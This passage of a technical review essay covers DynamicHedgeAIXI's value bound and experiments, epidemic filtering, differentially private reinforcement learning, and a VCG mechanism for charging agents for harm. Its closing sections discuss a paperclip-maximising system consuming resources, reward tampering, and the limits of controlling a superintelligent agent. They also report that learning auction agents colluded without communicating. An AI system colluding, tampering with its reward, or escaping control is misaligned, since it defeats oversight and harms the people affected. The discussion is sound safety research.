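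Yang-Zhao and colleagues call DynamicHedgeAIXI the "richest direct approximation of AIXI known to date", and Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper call it the current best in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The first description is fair of its models. One Φ-BCTW model with $D$ predicates already mixes over roughly $2^{2^D}$ trees, and DynamicHedgeAIXI mixes several such models and can keep adding more. Its planning, however, is further from AIXI's than that of MC-AIXI-CTW, which searched futures drawn from the mixture itself.

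### The value bound

The paper's main theoretical result concerns the agent's estimates of future reward. Let $V_\xi$ be the agent's estimate, the weighted average of what each model expects to earn under its own policy. Let $V_{\mu_t}$ be the estimate of a reference model $\mu_t$, which may change during the run. The theorem states that over $T$ steps

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V_\xi-V_{\mu_t}\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;4\,k\,H^3\,r_{\max}^2\,\ln|\bar M_T|.$$

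Here $H$ is the planning horizon, $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, and $|\bar M_T|$ is the number of different models the agent has had by step $T$. The paper describes $k$ as the number of times the reference model changes, but $k$ must count the stretches between changes, since otherwise the bound would be zero for a reference model that never changed.

An estimate can be wrong by at most about $Hr_{\max}$, so one step of maximal error adds about $H^2r_{\max}^2$ to the sum. Dividing the bound by this amount shows that the total squared error in each stretch is at most that of $4H\ln|\bar M_T|$ steps of maximal error. With a horizon of 14 and 30 models, that is about 190 steps. If a new model arrived every 4,000 steps and each one became the reference, the average squared error would be at most 5% of its maximum, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about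 22% of the maximum error.

The reference can switch only to a model that has just arrived, so the bound doesn't cover an environment in which a discarded model becomes useful again. The expectation is also over histories that the reference models generate, so the theorem compares the agent's estimates with those of the best available models in a world that behaves as those models predict. It doesn't show how much reward the agent earns in an environment that no model fits, which was the problem that motivated the work.

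The theorem as stated also lacks a condition it needs. The agent scores a model by how well it predicts the reward once the next state is known, but the value of an action also depends on which states are likely. For example, a coin might be tossed at every step, with a reward of 1 point for heads and a state that records how the coin landed. One model puts the chance of heads at 90% and another at 10%. Given the state, both predict the reward perfectly, so each keeps half the weight forever. If the 90% model is right, the agent expects 0.5 points per step instead of 0.9, so the summed error grows without limit and eventually exceeds the bound.

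The proof misses such cases because it wrongly assumes that the weights depend on observations as well as rewards. The problem is probably smaller in practice. Φ-BCTW models learn their state transitions from data, so two of them would not go on disagreeing about a coin. However, a model can still get a high weight when its states explain rewards well but are hard to predict, and such states are a poor basis for planning. Yang-Zhao and colleagues present the focus on reward as an advantage because it stops the agent from favouring models that are accurate about irrelevant details.

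### Tests with a simulated expert

In the experiments, Yang-Zhao and colleagues simulated the human operator with two pools of predicates for each problem, one informative and one mostly useless. The second pool contained random bits and noisy copies of informative predicates. The agent kept ten models at a time. Every 4,000 steps it dropped the one with the lowest weight and received a new one, already trained on the preceding 4,000 steps. The share of informative predicates in a new model started at 0.05 and rose by 0.05 each time, so the simulated operator steadily improved.

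The three test problems were biased rock-paper-scissors, Taxi and the epidemic simulation, all familiar from the 2022 paper:

| Problem | Predicates per model | Planning horizon | Simulations per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Taxi | 17 | 14 | 50 |
| Epidemic | 20 | 10 | 20 |

All four methods drew on the same pools of predicates, and each ran with five random seeds. DynamicHedgeAIXI and HedgeAIXI both did much better than U-Tree and PARSS on the epidemic problem and on Taxi. DynamicHedgeAIXI improved sooner than HedgeAIXI, especially on Taxi. This is the most informative comparison in the paper, because the two agents differ only in the weight they give to new models, and the result is what the weight rule predicts.

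Both Hedge agents fluctuated more than U-Tree on rock-paper-scissors, although DynamicHedgeAIXI eventually played optimally. The authors think the instability arose because weight kept moving to new models, and that U-Tree did well because the game needs only two predicates. The set-up may also have contributed, because the experimenters rounded down the number of informative predicates in each two-predicate model. A new model was therefore not guaranteed even one informative predicate until the informative share reached 0.5, after 36,000 steps, or two until it reached 1, after 76,000.

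The paper also plots the model weights between steps 40,000 and 60,000 of one epidemic run. About five new models arrived in that period. Each time, the leading model's weight dropped sharply, and the weights then settled quickly on the best predictor. Twice, the new model took the lead, so the mixture could adopt a better model soon after it arrived.

The rising learning curves are harder to interpret. All three problems used $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, in which the agent acts at random with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise follows its action rule. $\epsilon$ started at 0.999 or higher and shrank by a fixed factor at every step. On Taxi it would have fallen to about 14% by step 20,000, so some of the improvement came from acting at random less often. On the epidemic problem the listed factor is 0.999999, which would leave the agent still acting at random about 94% of the time at step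 60,000. The plotted weights therefore show how the mixture adapts to data from mostly random behaviour, and are weak evidence of how well the agent controls an epidemic.

The paper also does not compare the new agent with Φ-AIXI-CTW, which it extends. Running Φ-AIXI-CTW with the initial predicates would have shown how much the injected knowledge helped, and running it with the full informative pool would have shown how much the new agent lost by receiving that knowledge late.

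### The expert's burden

The simulated operator always had better predicates to offer, but a real operator would have to find them. Yang-Zhao and colleagues name this "transfer of a huge burden of learning to the human expert" as a key limitation. They suggest generating predicates semi-automatically, for example by running RF-BDD, the 2022 selection method, on small batches of recent data. This would save the expert some sorting, but RF-BDD can only choose among predicates that someone has already written. For the longer term, they point to predicate invention, in which a program constructs new predicates.

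New models can also come from a language model. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that keeps a weighted pool of scientific models and asks a language model for new ones when the best model in the pool predicts too poorly. The system then computes how well each proposed model explains all the data so far, which is practical because Murphy's main tests involve at most 25 experiments each. A good new model can therefore get the largest weight immediately, whereas DynamicHedge gives every new model the same neutral start. The system also picks experiments on which its models disagree, to gain information that DynamicHedgeAIXI's action rule does not take into account.

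Murphy reports that the system needs less data than the baselines, but its proposals can be wrong. After 15 experiments it had found the correct formula for one enzyme reaction, with an error of 0.002. For another reaction it proposed a wrong formula with an error of 0.115, above the pass mark of 0.05, while a competing system passed with 0.018. The system's goal is narrower than AIXI's, since it tries to predict the results of new experiments and does not have to earn reward while it learns.

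## Papers on filtering, privacy and the social cost of agents

Φ-AIXI-CTW and DynamicHedgeAIXI both group histories into states. In Yang-Zhao's first paper, *Conditions on Features for Temporal Difference-Like Methods to Converge*, Hutter, Yang-Zhao and Majeed (2019) had already shown that grouping states is safe for a different kind of learner, one that estimates a state's value as a weighted sum of numerical features. They proved that such methods reliably find the correct values only if every weighted sum that isn't zero everywhere reaches its highest and lowest values across a whole region of states that the agent visits, not just at single points. Most features fail this test, even when some weighted sum of them equals the true value exactly. Features that record only which group a state belongs to pass it, because their weighted sums are constant within each group.

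Two later papers deal with problems in controlling an epidemic: infections are hidden, and data about them are personal. A third is about what happens when several agents share an environment.

### Tracking hidden infections

An agent that manages an epidemic must estimate from test results who is probably infected. Filtering is the standard way to do this. At each step, a filter predicts how the hidden state has changed, then corrects the prediction using new observations. A particle filter uses a set of guesses, called particles, that each list a status for every person in the network. It moves each particle forward by simulation, weights it by how well it fits the new test results, and draws the next set of particles in proportion to the weights.

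Particle filtering breaks down in large populations. If tests are right 90% of the time, a particle that agrees with one more test result than another gets nine times its weight, and a particle that agrees with ten more gets about 3.5 billion times its weight. With thousands of results, differences this large are common, so almost every particle in the next set is a copy of the one with the most weight. Adding particles is impractical because the number required grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

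Chen, Lloyd and colleagues (2022), in *Belief Acquisition as Stochastic Filtering*, a paper that Yang-Zhao and Ng co-wrote and that first appeared under the title *Factored Conditional Filtering*, avoid the collapse by splitting the state into parts. In their main experiments, the filter keeps a separate distribution for each person, with one probability for each of the four statuses (susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered). A susceptible person $k$ escapes infection in the next step with probability

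$$\prod_{l\in N_k}(1-\beta q_l),$$

where $N_k$ is the set of the person's contacts, $q_l$ is the probability that contact $l$ is infectious, and $\beta$ is the chance that an infectious contact passes on the disease in one step. The filter then updates each person's probabilities with that person's own test result.

For example, let $\beta$ be 0.2, and let a susceptible person have two contacts who are infectious with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. The person stays susceptible with probability 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882 and has an 11.8% chance of becoming exposed. In the paper's simulations, 70% of exposed people but only 20% of susceptible people get a test at each step, and in one of the two disease settings 10% of results are wrong. In that setting, a positive result raises the probability that the person is exposed to 81%. If the person gets no test, the probability falls to 5%, because most exposed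 people get one.

Splitting makes the filter treat people's statuses as independent, although members of a household tend to fall ill together. Larger groups would capture more of these dependencies but bring back the risk of collapse. The approximation works best when people have few contacts. The largest network in the experiments has 1,134,890 people and 2,987,624 links, so the average person has about five contacts.

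The filter also needs the rates of transmission, onset of infectiousness, recovery and loss of immunity, which may be unknown. Chen and colleagues estimate them with a second filter that runs alongside the first. It can be an ordinary particle filter because it estimates only four numbers. Each of its 300 particles contains a candidate value for each rate and its own set of distributions for the whole population. A particle's weight depends on how well those distributions predict the latest test results. Small random changes to the candidate values at each step keep the particles from becoming identical.

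Chen and colleagues simulated one disease similar to COVID-19 and one similar to influenza. On the larger fixed networks, they ran each setting 100 times for 600 days. The error in the estimated statuses typically peaked around day 30, while the epidemic was changing fast, and settled at a lower, nearly constant level after about day 100. Errors in the rates followed a similar pattern. On a network of 6,474 nodes whose links kept changing, the errors in the statuses grew over time, but the estimated rates stayed reasonably accurate.

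The test conditions were favourable: the filter was given the network, the form of the disease model, the error rates of the tests and where the outbreak had started, and 90% of infectious people got a test each day. The paper shows that an agent could track an epidemic in a population of a million, but it does not cover how the agent would choose actions or test whether tracking would help it control the epidemic.

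### Learning from private data

The 2022 agent saw individual test results. Yang-Zhao and Ng (2024), in *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes*, instead give the agent only the proportion of people with each status, with random noise added. They aim for *differential privacy*. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$P(M(D)\in\Omega)\le e^{\epsilon}\,P(M(D')\in\Omega)+\delta$$

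for every set of outputs $\Omega$ and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's entry. The privacy budget $\epsilon$ limits how much one entry can affect the output, so a smaller budget means stronger privacy. With a budget of 0.1, changing one entry can raise the probability of any output by at most about 10%. With a budget of 5, it can multiply the probability by 148. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions.

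The guarantee weakens when the same person's data are used repeatedly, because an observer can average out the noise. If each of $T$ releases has a budget of $\epsilon'$, a standard theorem puts the total budget at

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}\;\epsilon'+T\epsilon'(e^{\epsilon'}-1).$$

The experiments ran for 500,000 steps with $\delta=10^{-5}$. For a target privacy budget of 1, Yang-Zhao and Ng give each step a budget of about 0.00015. The theorem then gives a total of about 0.5, so the actual guarantee is stronger than the target. Adding up the per-step budgets would have given 74.

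At each step, a trusted curator collects data from a sample of $N$ people. Changing one person's entry alters at most two proportions, by $1/N$ each, so the curator adds noise with an average size of $2/(N\epsilon')$ to every proportion. The curator then moves the result to the nearest valid set of proportions. Any learning algorithm can use these figures without weakening the privacy guarantee, because further calculation cannot recover information hidden by the noise. With a target privacy budget of 1, the noise averages 1.4 percentage points for a sample of a million people and 18 points for a sample of 74,000.

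Differential privacy hides whether a person's data were in the samples, but it does not always hide whether that person is ill. Yang-Zhao and Ng describe a close-knit community in which a very contagious flu infects either everyone or no one. Even a noisy count of infections shows which has happened, and so reveals each person's status. Hiding that status would usually take so much noise that the data would be useless.

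The paper's main theorem bounds how far the noise can shift the agent's estimates of long-term reward:

$$\|Q^*-\tilde Q^*\|_\infty\le O\!\left(\sqrt K\,e^{-\epsilon/(2\sqrt{2K})}+K\,e^{-\sqrt N\,\epsilon}+\frac{K^{3/2}}{\sqrt N}\right).$$

Here $Q^*$ is the best achievable value without the noise, $\tilde Q^*$ is the best achievable value with it, $K$ is the number of statuses, and $\epsilon$ is the budget for a single step. The last term shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The first term depends only on the budget and $K$, so a larger population alone cannot bring the bound to zero.

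At the budgets used in the experiments, the first term hardly shrinks. With four statuses, cutting it to a tenth of its starting value would take a budget of about 13 per step, compared with the 0.00015 above. The bound is loose because the proof counts any noisy state that differs from the true one as completely wrong, however close it is. The bound therefore does little to explain why the method worked in the simulations.

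Those simulations used DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of an AIXI approximation. DQN controlled epidemics on networks of 82,168, 196,591 and 1,134,890 people by choosing how many to quarantine, from none to all, starting with those who had the most contacts. The curator sampled about 90% of the population at each step, and each setting ran with five random seeds. With a target budget of 5 or more, DQN did almost as well as it did without privacy on all three networks. Its performance fell at budgets below 1, most of all on the smallest network, but on the largest it was still close to its performance without privacy at 0.5. The networks differ because the noise at 0.5 averages 2.7 percentage points on the largest and 37 on the smallest.

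### Making agents pay for harm

The paper closest to AI safety concerns the harm an agent does to others while pursuing its own reward. Ng and colleagues regard many imagined AI disasters as versions of the tragedy of the commons, in which each party gains from overusing a shared resource. Economists usually propose charging each party for the harm it causes, and the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is a way to calculate the charge.

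Each agent $i$ reports a value $v_i(a)$ for every possible joint action $a$. The mechanism chooses the action $a^*$ with the highest total value and charges agent $i$

$$p_i=\max_b\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(b)-\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(a^*).$$

The first term is the most the other agents could have had if agent $i$'s wishes had not counted, and the second is what they actually get. In one of the paper's examples, two agents want a treasure at the end of a tunnel that only one can enter. The first agent values it at 100 and the second at 90. The first agent goes in and pays 90, which is what the second agent loses, so it gains 10. Neither agent can do better by lying. If the second agent claimed a value of 110, it would win but pay 100 for something worth only 90 to it.

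In AIXI's setting, an action can matter long after the agent takes it, so Ng and colleagues have each agent submit a new valuation at every step, based on the whole history. This valuation is the agent's expected future rewards minus its expected future payments, assuming the mechanism keeps choosing the actions. The agents can use different learning algorithms and plan over different periods.

A second example shows why valuations have to account for the other agents. A factory can make one unit of a product in each of two steps, and the product spoils if nobody uses it at once. Three agents value a unit at 100, 80 and 60, but the third arrives only in time for the second step. If each agent plans as though it could choose every later action itself, it reports its full value for every possible first action. All first actions then tie, and the mechanism may waste a unit on the absent agent.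 With the paper's valuations, the first two agents get one unit each, in either order. Each pays 60, because the third agent would have received the second unit if either of them had been absent.

Ng and colleagues prove that an agent does best by reporting its true valuation if all the others do the same, and that no agent loses by taking part if all valuations are non-negative. The proofs assume that every agent fully knows the environment and the mechanism, which the authors acknowledge is extreme. They propose that agents such as DynamicHedgeAIXI learn their valuations from experience, but cite earlier findings that truthfulness is harder to ensure when agents are still learning their valuations.

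### Paperclips and refineries

The paper applies the mechanism to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI system that is told to make paperclips and turns all available resources into them. Ng and colleagues argue that the mechanism would eventually stop production, because extra paperclips would bring the system less and less reward while other agents would place a growing value on stopping. Production would end once the combined value those agents placed on stopping exceeded the value the system placed on continuing.

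Relying on the first force assumes away much of the problem, since the danger in the original story comes from a system whose appetite for paperclips does not fade. The second works only if the other agents' interests carry enough weight. If stopping were worth 1,000 to them in total and continuing were worth 10,000 to the system, the mechanism would let the system continue and charge it 1,000. Ng and colleagues accept a version of this objection, writing that the agents need a roughly level playing field and that social controls could not restrain a single superintelligent agent whose welfare outweighed everyone else's. They also assume that other safeguards stop the system from tampering with its own reward.

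In the pollution case, two oil refineries earn 20 cents per litre of fuel before any pollution charge, and one emits twice as much as the other for the same output. With no charge, both produce at full capacity and together emit 302,664 tons of greenhouse gas a day. A price of $190 per ton cuts this to 28,682. The third option caps emissions at 15,000 tons and auctions the permits in five equal batches. The higher bidder wins each batch and pays the other's bid, as VCG requires.

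If each refinery always bids what a batch is worth to it at that moment, the cleaner one wins 9,000 permits and the other 6,000. They pay $11.2 million in total, or about $750 per permit. Ng and colleagues then replaced these simple bidders with agents that used Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method:

| Bidders | Average price per permit | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Bid the full value of each batch | about $750 | $3.1m and $5.3m |
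| Learn to maximise own profit | about $100 | about $9m each |
| Learn to maximise joint profit | $0 | $19.49m together |

Agents rewarded for joint profit learned to collude without communicating, seeing only how many permits each refinery held. When each agent was instead rewarded for its own profit and penalised for its rival's, the price eventually fluctuated around $550.

The cap limited emissions in every case, but the payments stopped reflecting what the permits were worth. Even an honest auction would not have measured the damage from pollution, because the people who suffer it do not bid. Each refinery pays for the permits it takes from the other, and the public relies on whoever sets the cap for protection. An appendix describes a different mechanism, meant to resist collusion, in which the payments between agents add up to zero.

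The authors' most serious objection to the scheme is that, outside platforms built to enforce it, nothing would compel a powerful agent to submit its valuations or pay, so it would not work on agents "in the wild". They also cite a result that in some efficient multi-agent systems the most patient agent eventually dictates the outcome. They defend the ideal mechanism as a benchmark for more practical ones.

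The paper presents economic controls as a supplement to work on the goals of individual agents. Its authors think it is important to give AI systems the right goals and constraints from the start, since adding them to a superintelligent system later may be impossible. They expect no single control to be enough, but think several together might be. This is a joint position, and it is unclear whether Yang-Zhao has commented publicly on AI risk elsewhere.
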